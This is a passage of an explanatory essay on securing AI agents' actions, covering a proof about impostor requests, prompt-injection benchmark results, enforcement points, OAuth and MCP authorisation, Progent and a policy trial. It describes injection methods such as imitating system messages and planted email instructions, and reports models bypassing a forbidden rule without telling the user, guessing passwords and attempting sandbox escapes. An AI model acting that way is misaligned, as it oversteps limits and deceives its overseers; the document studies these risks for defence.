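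Suppose a supervisor and a customer each open a chat with the shop's assistant. Each claims to be the shift supervisor and asks for a $300 refund on the same order, in the same words. The harness passes on what they typed but not which accounts they are using, so the model receives the same text, x, both times. Any rule f that reads only this text and answers "issue" or "refuse" must give both people the same answer, f(x). If that answer is "issue", the customer gets a refund that only a supervisor may order, and if it is "refuse", the supervisor cannot do her job.

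Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove this as Proposition 1 of *Conflux*, using a document instead of a chat. In one case the document's author has permission for the requested action, and in the other an adversary without permission wrote exactly the same words. A defence that uses only the model's input cannot tell the cases apart. The record of who wrote the document would distinguish them. *Conflux* classes that record as system-level information, meaning facts held outside the model, such as identities and permissions. Model-level information is whatever the model represents or produces, including its judgement that a passage is an instruction.

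The paper's proposition is worded a little too strongly. It states that no deterministic defence of this kind can guarantee that an unauthorised action never goes through, but a defence that refuses everything does guarantee this, as the paper later acknowledges. The proof does establish that no such defence can refuse the adversary and still serve the authorised person, which is enough for step 3.

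The proof covers rules that always give the same answer to the same text, whereas a language model's answers vary from run to run. Randomness does not help. Let q(x) be the probability that the assistant issues the refund after reading x. It wrongly refuses the supervisor with probability 1 − q(x) and wrongly pays the customer with probability q(x), so the two error rates always add up to 1:

(1 − q(x)) + q(x) = 1

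An assistant that grants 99% of supervisors' requests also grants 99% of requests from impostors who send the same message. A more suspicious assistant refuses more impostors, but also more supervisors.

Real impostors will not copy a supervisor word for word, but a standard result in statistics extends the proof to imperfect imitation. Let d be the total variation distance between the messages that supervisors send and those that impostors send. This is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of sending a message from any given set. It is 0 if the imitation is perfect and 1 if the groups never send the same message. For any rule that reads only the message:

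P(refuse a supervisor) + P(admit an impostor) ≥ 1 − d

If impostors imitate well enough that d is 0.2, a shop that refuses only 5% of its real supervisors must admit at least 75% of the impostors.

### What impostors can type and what systems can know

The claim that the model decides from the text it receives is true almost by construction, since the harness gives it nothing else. Some models also accept sound or images, but the same proof applies to those inputs if an impostor can reproduce them. The model can also call a tool that looks up the account in use. An impostor can't forge that result by typing, but the decision then also depends on system-level information that the harness supplies.

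A supervisor who knows a secret, such as a passcode, can type something into the chat that an impostor cannot. The model would then need something to compare it with. If the harness puts the correct code in the model's input, a customer may talk the model into revealing it. If a separate tool compares the codes, ordinary software is doing the authentication, and the shop might as well have the supervisor sign in before the chat begins.

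The system identifies the person asking by the account in use, so somebody who steals a supervisor's password gets her permissions too. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt therefore assume that authentication is accurate and do not claim to prove it. Some agents also take messages from people without accounts, such as strangers who email a company. The system cannot identify these senders, which is reason enough to withhold a supervisor refund. To catch text planted by a stranger, the system also needs the record of whose text the model has read.

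A system can also hold the right information and fail to use it, as happened in the Instagram breach if Meta's account is accurate.

### Showing the model who is asking

The argument has a gap between steps 4 and 5, because the harness could show the model the verified identity. It would state in a system message, which customers cannot write to, that the signed-in account belongs to a customer. The supervisor's chat would have a different line. The two inputs would then differ even if both people typed the same words, so the proof would no longer apply. A rule based on the whole input could pay one person and refuse the other, and a model that obeyed it perfectly would get every case right.

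Buckley and Schroeder de Witt avoid this difficulty by assuming "worst-case model behaviour", under which the model may propose anything. Nobody can safely leave a decision to such a model, however much information it has. The assumption is sensible for somebody who wants a guarantee, but a shop cannot use it to estimate its risk with an actual model. To do that, the shop needs to know how reliably the model follows the harness's input while a customer argues otherwise.

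Some failures are to be expected because of how language models process text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C compares language models with databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the typed value so that the database never treats the value as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, including both the identity line and the customer's story.

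David C, a technical director at the centre, therefore considers it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Programmers could repair Hardy's compiler, but he thinks they can only reduce the risk in a language model. He advises designers to focus on deterministic safeguards, which do not rely on a language model, to limit what the system can do. He also advises them to assume that an attacker who controls the model can do the worst that its tools allow. He suggests that if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

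His account of tokens explains why training offers no guarantee, but it does not show how often a well-trained model fails. In principle, a model might learn to respect the identity line almost perfectly.

But the harness can show the model a verified identity only if it already has one, so it can compare the customer's role with the recorded permission itself, in a few lines of code, before it carries out a refund. For the supervisor refund, this takes the shop almost no work. Even if models are not gullible, the check is worth adding if code compares two values more reliably than a model does. The mismatches that agents overlooked in *KC-Bench* are evidence that it does. The model should probably see the identity too, so it can explain to the customer why the refund is unavailable instead of proposing one that the harness will refuse.

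### How often models give in

Claims that a defence resists attack can be judged against the results in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Many of the original tests had used fixed lists of known attacks, but Nasr and colleagues let attackers see how a defence responded, revise the attack and try again, with ample computing power. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

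| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Four separate detectors | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

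The result for Spotlighting is directly relevant to the identity line, because both depend on the model giving special weight to marked text. Fixed attacks in the same benchmark had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences. Against models trained to resist attacks, Nasr and colleagues' automated attacker succeeded mostly by imitating system messages. A customer could likewise imitate the harness's statement of who is signed in.

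On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, participants in a public competition collectively succeeded in every case, compared with 69% for automated search. Nasr and colleagues stress that their percentages are not comparable across defences because they used each defence's own test. Some of those tests also concerned forbidden information instead of unauthorised actions. The study is strong evidence against trusting results from fixed attacks, but it provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

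Newer models resist much better, but none is immune. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large public competition they ran with AI companies and the British and American government institutes that test AI. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts to plant instructions that 13 leading models would follow, and every model was successfully attacked at least once.

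Gray Swan, the security firm behind the competition, and its partners then built a benchmark with 28 new scenarios. Anthropic reported results on this benchmark in the system card, or safety report, that it published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The test used 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but it tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models through public services that may have had some.

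Those attacks were a fixed set, so Nasr and colleagues would call the test weak. Anthropic also used attackers that learn from their failures. In coding tasks, one such attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With Opus 5's extended reasoning switched on, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. It had been trained against earlier models, so one trained against Opus 5 might have done better.

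The most impressive result is for web browsing. In 129 scenarios with ten attempts each, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, compared with 31.5% for Opus 4.8. When Anthropic switched on auto mode, no attack succeeded. In a post quoted by Willison, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet". The Decoder ran an article titled *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

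Even so, the zero failures were measured on the whole system. Auto mode inspects incoming content for planted instructions and uses a separate classifier to block dangerous tool calls, so part of the protection lies outside the model that does the work. But the classifier relies on learned judgement, which can be wrong in ways that a comparison of two values cannot. Also, if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of similar ones, a true failure rate as high as about 2.3% would still be consistent with zero failures at the 95% confidence level.

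OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra also describes the model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no success rate. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content than when they were typed directly into the chat.

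Attackers have improved as well. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and tried it in a copy of an earlier Gray Swan contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. It found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. The target is an old model, and OpenAI can use the same tool to train better defences. Still, tests against past attackers may overstate how well a model will resist future ones.

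None of these tests quite matches the shop's problem. They mostly measure whether a model follows text planted by a stranger, whereas the impostor uses his own chat to lie about who he is. *SEA* comes closer with its simulated frauds, but it did not test whether a model would disregard a verified role in its system message. A shop that let the model decide on supervisor refunds would have to guess how often the model would believe an impostor, which is the failure that matters most to the shop.

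### Counting repeated attempts

By the earlier formula for repeated, independent attempts, an attacker who succeeds 1% of the time has this chance of at least one success in 100 tries:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The table uses published results to check the assumption that attempts are independent. It compares the success rates testers measured over multiple attempts with the rates independence would predict from the success rate for one attempt. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat and are for the model operating a computer through its screen.

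| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The prediction is too high every time, and by a large margin when there are many attempts, probably because failures cluster. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All of them came from one of the 14 scenarios, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded.

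Clustering affects the arithmetic in a predictable direction. Let pᵢ be the chance of success in scenario i, and p̄ the average across scenarios. Even if attempts within each scenario are independent:

average of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)ⁿ

The 63% is therefore closer to an upper limit for a typical system than to a forecast, unless attackers learn from their failures. A shop that doesn't know whether its assistant resembles the 13 resistant scenarios or the weak one still has little reason to be reassured, because an attacker who can try many shops will look for one with a weak assistant.

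Across all the businesses, the expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the average success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. At a rate of 0.2%, 100,000 attempts should produce about 200 successes. By contrast, a working check on the signed-in role gives a customer's account no supervisor refunds, however many times the customer asks.

Repeated attempts expose an attacker. Anthropic notes that its test conditions favoured attackers, since real ones usually have no copy of the target to practise on and risk detection when they keep trying. David C recommends logging failed tool calls for this reason. The shop could easily block an account that has asked for a supervisor refund forty times. Planted text is harder to notice, because a single web page can deliver it to every agent that reads the page, without the attacker contacting the shop.

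### Better models and the customer-service comparison

Someone who favours relying on the model can make a good case from these numbers. Attack success rates in the browser test fell by almost 90% from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. If such improvements continue, models may come to fail less often than the software around them, which people sometimes get wrong. Meta's address check was ordinary software, and by Meta's account it failed for six weeks. A faulty rule fails every time its conditions are met, while a good model might detect that something was wrong.

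This is a reason to test the software properly. The shop has a few roles and two kinds of refund, so its programmers can try every combination, and a repaired check stays repaired until somebody changes the code. They cannot try every story a customer might tell the model, and each new model has to be tested again. Newer or more capable models are not always more resistant. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 but 0.93% against the less capable Claude Sonnet 5.

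OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent AI model" to resist deception better than a person. That may well be right when the deception leaves some trace, such as a story that contradicts itself. But when an honest message and a dishonest one are identical, no model, however intelligent, can tell from the text which one it has received. A very intelligent model would presumably realise this and ask for proof, which something outside the conversation would have to verify.

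OpenAI does not base its own designs on that expectation. It compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. The worker acts for an employer but deals with people who may lie, for instance by claiming that a refund never arrived, or may threaten harm unless they get one. The employer supplies rules but still expects some customers to mislead the worker, so deterministic systems cap the refunds that a customer can receive and flag possible phishing emails. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human would work under in the same job and applying them to the AI agent.

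The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to the comparison, arguing that fraud exploits human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, which training can reduce, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models that their developers ought to fix. On this view, the comparison makes it seem acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do. The objection is fair if a company uses the comparison to excuse a weak product. But it does not weaken the case for the cap on refunds, which limits the loss whatever causes the mistake and would be more necessary if training could not remove the flaw.

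OpenAI's optimism about intelligent models is also compatible with its earlier caution, because a model could outperform every clerk and still sometimes give in. In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

### What fixed rules cannot decide

A shop with a fixed refund rule approves any request that meets the terms, even if the owner is lying about a broken item or a supervisor is refunding her friends. A model that reads the conversation might notice that the owner has changed her story. Fixed rules also exclude honest people whose situations nobody foresaw. A shop that tried to cover every case with rules would keep adding conditions and still get some cases wrong.

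Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's Proposition 2 states a related limit, that system-level information alone cannot choose between two permitted actions. Suppose a customer has bought a lamp and a kettle, and both orders qualify for a standard refund. She might write that the kettle leaks or that the lamp flickers. Her account, orders and recorded permissions would be the same either way, but only the refund for the faulty item would be right. A rule based only on the permissions has to refuse both refunds or choose one arbitrarily.

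Their remedy is to require both kinds of decision. If S(a) means that the system permits action a, and M(a) means that the model selects it, then the action goes ahead only if both hold:

S(a) ∧ M(a)

The model can select the kettle for a refund, ask a question or refuse to act, but it cannot add to what the system permits. If the kettle's owner lies that it is broken and the model accepts the claim, she gets at most the standard refund on her own order. The model can also withhold a permitted refund that looks fraudulent. It will sometimes be wrong, and the limit outside the model does not help an honest customer whose refund the model refuses.

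The proposition does not prove that the shop needs a language model. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt allow that a goal supplied by the user could settle the choice, and she could supply it by ticking "kettle" on a web form. The model is useful because customers describe problems in their own words, often without knowing which remedy to ask for. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also leave open whether every good design that mixes the two kinds of information can be split so neatly into one decision by the system and one by the model.

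### Mistakes without an attacker

The proof depends on an impostor, but a check outside the model also catches errors that nobody provoked, because it applies the same limits whether the model was deceived or made a mistake. If the assistant misreads a $30 refund as $300, the harness refuses it because a refund of that size requires a supervisor's authority and the assistant proposed it in a customer's chat.

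Anthropic found such errors while monitoring its own use of Opus 5. In one case, a nearly finished version used a command-line tool to fetch a web page, although its instructions forbade this. In its written reasoning, it mentioned the rule and then argued for an exception, and it did not tell the user. An earlier version was accidentally logged out of a service and tried common passwords before finding another way in. Anthropic saw attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored.

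Better resistance to attackers does not seem to make a model better at following its constraints. In Anthropic's automated audit, Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8, though it resisted planted instructions far better. A shop could therefore buy a model that strangers rarely mislead and still find that it sometimes reasons its way around the refund policy.

A limit outside the model worked in another of Anthropic's cases. An earlier version of Opus 5 tried to search the web from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to restrict what it could reach. It used a technique for getting around the network restrictions, but the sandbox lacked the weakness the technique needed, so the request failed regardless of the model's reasons for making it.

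Permission limits enforced outside the model stop only the mistakes that exceed them. If a customer complains about a kettle and the assistant refunds their lamp instead, the payment goes through because the shop's records permit both refunds.

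## Limits checked at each tool call

Every refund has to pass through the software that decides on refunds. This software, called the enforcement point, sits between the model and the payment company and allows, holds or refuses each tool call. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a working design and reports a large test of it.

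### A supervisor refund, step by step

A supervisor signs in to the shop's assistant and asks it to refund $300 on order 1182. The model proposes a tool call that specifies the action, the order and the amount. The harness then attaches the assistant's and the supervisor's identities from its own records. If the model has written "requested by a supervisor" in the call, the enforcement point ignores that text.

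A component that Millstone and colleagues call a connector translates the call into terms that a rule can use:

| Part of the request | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Principal (agent) | The shop's assistant | Harness |
| Principal (person) | The supervisor's account | Sign-in system |
| Action | Supervisor refund | Model's tool call |
| Resource | Order 1182 | Model's tool call |
| Amount | $300 | Model's tool call |
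| Already refunded on this order | $0 | Shop's records |

The enforcement point compares these values with the shop's policy and returns one of three answers. "Permit" lets the call go ahead, "deny" stops it, and "hold" stores it until an authorised person decides whether to send it. The answer is "deny" if no rule allows the call, or if the identity lookup or the policy software is broken. The supervisor's request fits the shop's rule, so the answer is "permit".

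An impostor can get the model to propose the same call, but the second row would then contain a customer's account, and the answer would be "deny" regardless of what he had told the model.

The software attaches the shop's payment credential and sends the call only after a "permit", so the model never holds the credential. The payment company's reply comes back through the enforcement point, which can remove details such as the customer's card number before the model reads the reply.

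The check works only on calls that pass through it. Millstone and colleagues point out that a tool removed from the list the model sees still needs the check if it works when called. An agent that can run commands on a computer might also contact the payment company directly. If the shop keeps its payment credential only at the enforcement point, that agent will have no credential to present. But some harmful actions don't require a credential, such as sending customer records to an outside website.

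Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the internet company Cloudflare, therefore adds a second check on network connections, which limits the outside addresses the agent's machine can reach. This check can usually detect where traffic is going but not what it means, so it couldn't distinguish a $30 refund from a $300 one. The second check helps because a bug in one check need not disable the other, though a mistake in the policy they share would affect both.

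The connector has to cover everything the service can do. If the payment company adds a "store credit" action and nobody updates the connector, the enforcement point must refuse that action. Otherwise, the action becomes a way around the refund rules. Filtering replies is even harder because most tools don't describe their output in a form that software can use. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular servers, of which only 234 did.

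### The owner's ceiling and the agent's own policy

At the shop, the finance manager is responsible for refunds, while a developer builds the assistant and knows what it needs. Millstone and colleagues give each of them a policy. The person responsible for the data or service writes the owner policy, which sets the ceiling. The agent policy applies to one registered agent and can only narrow what the owner allows. If the three answers are ranked from strictest to loosest, the combined answer is the stricter of the two:

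deny < hold < permit

result = min(owner's answer, agent policy's answer)

Suppose the owner policy permits only refunds of up to $500 ordered by a signed-in supervisor. The developer is wary of large refunds but careless about who asks for them, so the agent policy lets anyone order a refund of up to $200 and holds larger ones.

| Request | Owner policy | Agent policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
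| Supervisor, $150 | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Supervisor, $300 | Permit | Hold | Hold |
| Supervisor, $600 | Deny | Hold | Deny |
| Customer, $150 | Deny | Permit | Deny |

The developer's caution takes effect in the second row. In the last row, the developer's carelessness does no harm, because an agent policy cannot make a call eligible unless the owner policy already allows it.

The same principle covers requests for information. In an example from Millstone and colleagues, the owner policy lets an agent list work items and see certain fields. The agent policy restricts the list to one team, caps it at 100 items and has its own set of allowed fields. When the agent submits a query, the software adds the condition that items must belong to the team. It returns at most the number of items requested or 100, whichever is smaller, and shows only the fields that both policies allow.

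Millstone and colleagues prove that adding a restriction to either policy never gives the agent more permissions, and that the order of the rules makes no difference. The proof relies mainly on the fact that adding a value cannot raise a minimum and adding a set cannot enlarge an intersection. It doesn't cover a new "permit" rule in the owner policy, which is supposed to widen the ceiling. It also assumes that the harness identifies the agent correctly. An agent with no policy of its own gets the owner's full ceiling, so an agent that could hide its identity would gain permissions by doing so. A cautious organization would refuse calls from unregistered agents.

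This arrangement doesn't correct an owner who sets the wrong ceiling. If the finance manager types $5,000 instead of $500, the enforcement point will apply the $5,000 limit. Millstone and colleagues write their rules in Cedar, a language for authorisation policies. Existing programs can check Cedar policies for rules that conflict, never take effect or block everything, but they can't detect that the manager meant $500. They also don't examine the connector, where an error can be just as serious. If the connector reads amounts as cents and the payment company reads them as dollars, a $300 refund is checked as $3 and can pass limits that should block it.

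A similar error can occur when software combines a user's query with a rule. Suppose an employee asks for orders that are "late or damaged" and the policy adds "and from the Leeds branch". Software that joins the text carelessly may search for orders that are late, or that are both damaged and from Leeds. The employee would then see late orders from every branch. Millstone and colleagues require a connector to deny the request if it cannot combine the conditions correctly.

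Silverlock observes that policy owners may also grant too much on purpose, to avoid support requests. He proposes comparing each task's permissions with a record of what agents used, and suggesting the removal of any that go unused over many successful runs. A person still has to review each suggestion, since an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency. Adding permissions needs more care, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. In Silverlock's design, approved changes apply only to future tasks, so an agent cannot gain permissions for its current task by repeating denied requests.

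### Limits carried by the credential

The shop can rely less on the enforcement point by using a narrower credential. Many online services issue credentials through OAuth, a family of standards in which an authorisation server gives a program a token to present to a service. The token can list scopes, which are named permissions such as reading files.

Scopes are too coarse for the supervisor refund, because a scope called "supervisor refunds" would cover every order. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a way to state finer limits. Their standard dates from 2023, and Lodderstedt and colleagues give the example of permission to transfer 45 euros to one particular merchant. The shop could request a token containing something like this:

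{ "type": "refund", "order": "1182", "max_amount": 300, "currency": "USD" }

A payment company that enforced these limits would refuse a $400 refund, or a refund on another order, even if the shop's software had allowed it. But the company has to understand the fields. According to a draft by Zehavi (2026), *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, the standard gives programs no common way to find out which details a service expects, so they rely on arrangements made separately.

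Another standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, lets a program trade one token for another. The harness could trade the supervisor's sign-in token for one that works only at the refund service. How narrow the new token is depends on the authorisation server, as Silverlock notes. McGuinness (2026) reports in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that systems are also inconsistent in how they record that the assistant is acting for the supervisor.

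Another standard ties a token to a secret key held by the harness, so a thief who copies the token cannot use it. Silverlock notes that the proof that the harness holds the key covers the address and type of each request but not its contents. The amount of a refund could therefore change after the policy check without invalidating the proof. He proposes that the software freeze the complete request, check it, and send that same request.

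Agents increasingly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) calls the industry standard for connecting agents to applications. MCP uses OAuth for authorisation, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. A tool server that uses it must check that each token was issued for that server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids the server from passing the token it receives to another service.

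That prohibition prevents a token meant for one service from working at another. It also makes the tool server a deputy, acting on others' requests with its own permissions. If the shop's refund server receives a token from the assistant, it must use a different token at the payment company, which then sees the server's permissions and not the supervisor's, so the refund server must check who may order what. Silverlock points out that MCP does not define rules for individual tools or the details of a call, so the harness or the tool server has to supply them.

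MCP also has a procedure for obtaining more permissions during a task. When a token lacks a required scope, the server should refuse the call and name the scopes it requires. A program acting for a user should then request a new token that combines the scopes it has already requested with the new ones. Used this way, the procedure adds permissions as the task continues, whereas the safest agents never gain any. A misled agent could start the procedure by attempting a forbidden call.

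The limit then holds only if the authorisation server, or the person it asks for consent, refuses the added scope. At the shop, the server should never issue a supervisor scope for a customer's session, even if the customer clicks "agree". Silverlock applies the same principle by requiring any added scope to stay within a ceiling fixed at the start of the task.

The July 2026 revision of MCP made six changes to authorisation, including a clearer version of this procedure. Tabata (2026) describes them in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* as applications of established OAuth practice, with no fundamentally new concepts. The changes help programs confirm which server issued a token, which is useful when an agent deals with dozens of services, but they do not determine whether a particular action, such as a $300 refund, is allowed.

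### Progent and policies drafted by a model

An owner's ceiling has to cover everything an assistant might legitimately do, so it is often much wider than one task needs. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a policy language and software that set narrower limits for each task. A rule names a tool, states conditions on the details of the call, and allows or forbids calls that meet them. For example:

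allow refund when order = 1182 and amount ≤ 300

Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows. When Progent blocks a call, it returns the reason and a suggestion to try something else, whereas the system from Millstone and colleagues returns only a failure. The explanation helps an honest agent finish its work, but it would also help an attacker learn where the limits are.

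Nobody could write rules by hand for every request, so a language model drafts them from the user's task and revises them as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks an agent to do the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The agent finds that Alice wants a summary of recent emails posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model then proposes allowing the agent to read email and post to Slack, and later narrows the Slack permission to that account. But one of the recent emails contains planted instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If these instructions fool the model that drafts the rules, the model may propose allowing the agent to forward the inbox too.

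To catch this, Progent uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. It looks for any tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Lowering the refund limit from $300 to $200 passes this test. Allowing refunds on any order fails it, because the agent could then refund order 1183, which it couldn't before, so somebody has to approve the change. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals. In the experiments, 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval.

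Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions. The agent and the policy writer both used GPT-4o, now an old model.

| Set-up | Successful attacks on AgentDojo |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy, never revised | 2.5% |
| Policy revised, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Policy revised, a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

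The agent completed its proper tasks about as often as before. On ASB, a second benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed, and handwritten rules reduced the rate to 0%.

The 1.0% figure is weak evidence about the solver, because Shi and colleagues set the test to approve every expansion the solver found, imitating a careless user. The low rate mainly reflects how well the model drafted rules against these particular attacks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text may lead Progent's updates to relax its limits, and that its guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete policies. The solver addresses the first problem only if whoever reviews the expansions refuses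 the bad ones.

Shi and colleagues also assume that Progent's user is honest, so a model that drafts rules from an impostor's request may well allow him a supervisor refund. The shop therefore needs fixed rules that no draft can override. Progent supports these, and Shi and colleagues state that the combined policy never allows more than the fixed one. But under their published algorithm, a call that the fixed policy does not mention passes to the drafted policy, which may allow it. The shop would have to load an explicit ban on supervisor refunds into every customer's session. Millstone and colleagues' design already forbids any call that the owner policy does not mention.

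The easiest way to install Progent is to place it between an existing agent and its outside tools, which requires no changes to the agent's code. Installed this way, Progent cannot check tools built into the agent. To check those too, developers can add Progent inside the agent with a few lines of code.

### The trial with simulated company systems

Millstone and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison here between written instructions and an enforcement point. They work for Redpanda Data, which runs a fuller version of the system in production and so has an interest in the result. They tested a simplified version on simulated copies of Jira, a work-tracking tool, and ServiceNow, an IT support tool.

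The trial had 71 tasks based on 35 scenarios and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. It covered 17 combinations of model and safeguards, with some sets of safeguards tested on only one model. Each task was run three times in each combination, for a total of 3,621 runs. In the main comparison, all four models received six written rules about handling data, and half of the runs also used the enforcement point.

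A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or the agent completed a forbidden change. A trial counted as a safe and useful completion if the agent did the allowed work without such a failure and without paraphrasing a protected fact. Another AI model judged whether the work was done and whether the answer revealed a protected fact.

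| Outcome | No rules | Written rules | Written rules and enforcement point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful completion | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

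Adding the enforcement point cut failures from 57.6% to 0.2%. Some scenarios contributed many more tasks than others, so Millstone and colleagues also calculated the reduction with each scenario weighted equally. It was then 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). The written rules alone did not produce fewer failures in any scenario.

Most of the failures involved data the model should not have seen. For the refund shop, the closest measure is the rate of forbidden changes, which fell from 5.5% to zero. Overall failures fell much more, partly because the enforcement point removes secrets before the model reads a tool's reply. A written rule can stop an agent from repeating a secret, but the trial has already failed once the tool has returned the secret to the model.

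An AI reviewer that checked the agent's messages had the same disadvantage, because by the time it read a message, the agent had already seen the data or made the change. With Claude Sonnet, 58.6% of trials using the reviewer failed, compared with none using the enforcement point.

In 20 of the tasks, another AI model played an attacker that adjusted its approach after each reply, for up to 15 turns. The attacker caused a failure in 173 of 231 completed runs when the agent had only the written rules, and in 2 of 227 when the agent also had the enforcement point.

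Preventing failures depended on controlling the contents of permitted records as well as access to them. With Claude Sonnet, restricting which records the agent could reach prevented failure in 46.7% of trials. Removing sensitive fields raised this to 69.4%, and hiding certain values and blocking some changes raised it to 88.6%. Searching the remaining text for secrets such as passwords raised it to 100%, though a search for known patterns could miss a secret written in an unusual form.

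The enforcement point also reduced the share of tasks fulfilled from 79.1% to 60.9%. Much of this drop was intended, because the policy was meant to deny ten tasks and hold two. The scoring still counted the requested actions as work to complete, so the protected agents scored zero on all twelve. If agents with only the written rules fulfilled those twelve at their average rate, the blocked tasks account for about 13 of the 18 points lost. The rest would come from tasks where the agent received less information or could make fewer changes.

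Safe and useful completion rose by 21.8 points when each scenario had equal weight, with an interval from 9.5 to 35.2. The gain was 19.1 points with a second AI judge. No human checked either judge's decisions. The measure also favors the enforcement point because it counts every exposure of protected data as unsafe, even when the final answer would have revealed nothing.

The trial can't settle how often the enforcement point would obstruct ordinary work in a business, because only five of the 71 tasks should have passed through unchanged. The policies were written for the simulated systems and fixed before the main run, so the trial did not measure the effect of a poor policy written by a busy manager.

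The trial also did not test the production system's broader controls on changes to records, or its persistent system for human approval. The simplified version could hold a call but could not send it on after someone approved it. The trial is evidence that the agent policy would hold the $300 refund, but not that the refund would go through correctly once a manager approved it.

A fault in the simulated systems affected 116 trials in the main comparison. The simulation sometimes ran too broad a search after the enforcement point had combined a user's query with the policy. Without those trials, the weighted reduction was 40.5 points, so the fault hardly changed the result. It still shows how a correct rule can fail in the software that carries it out.

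### Secrets inferred from permitted answers

The enforcement point can remove an email address from a reply, but the agent may still work it out. Across 1,065 trials with all the controls, four final answers contained a protected address that had never reached the model. The agent had combined a visible name with the company's usual format for addresses. In some cases, it gave the address while explaining why it could not disclose it.

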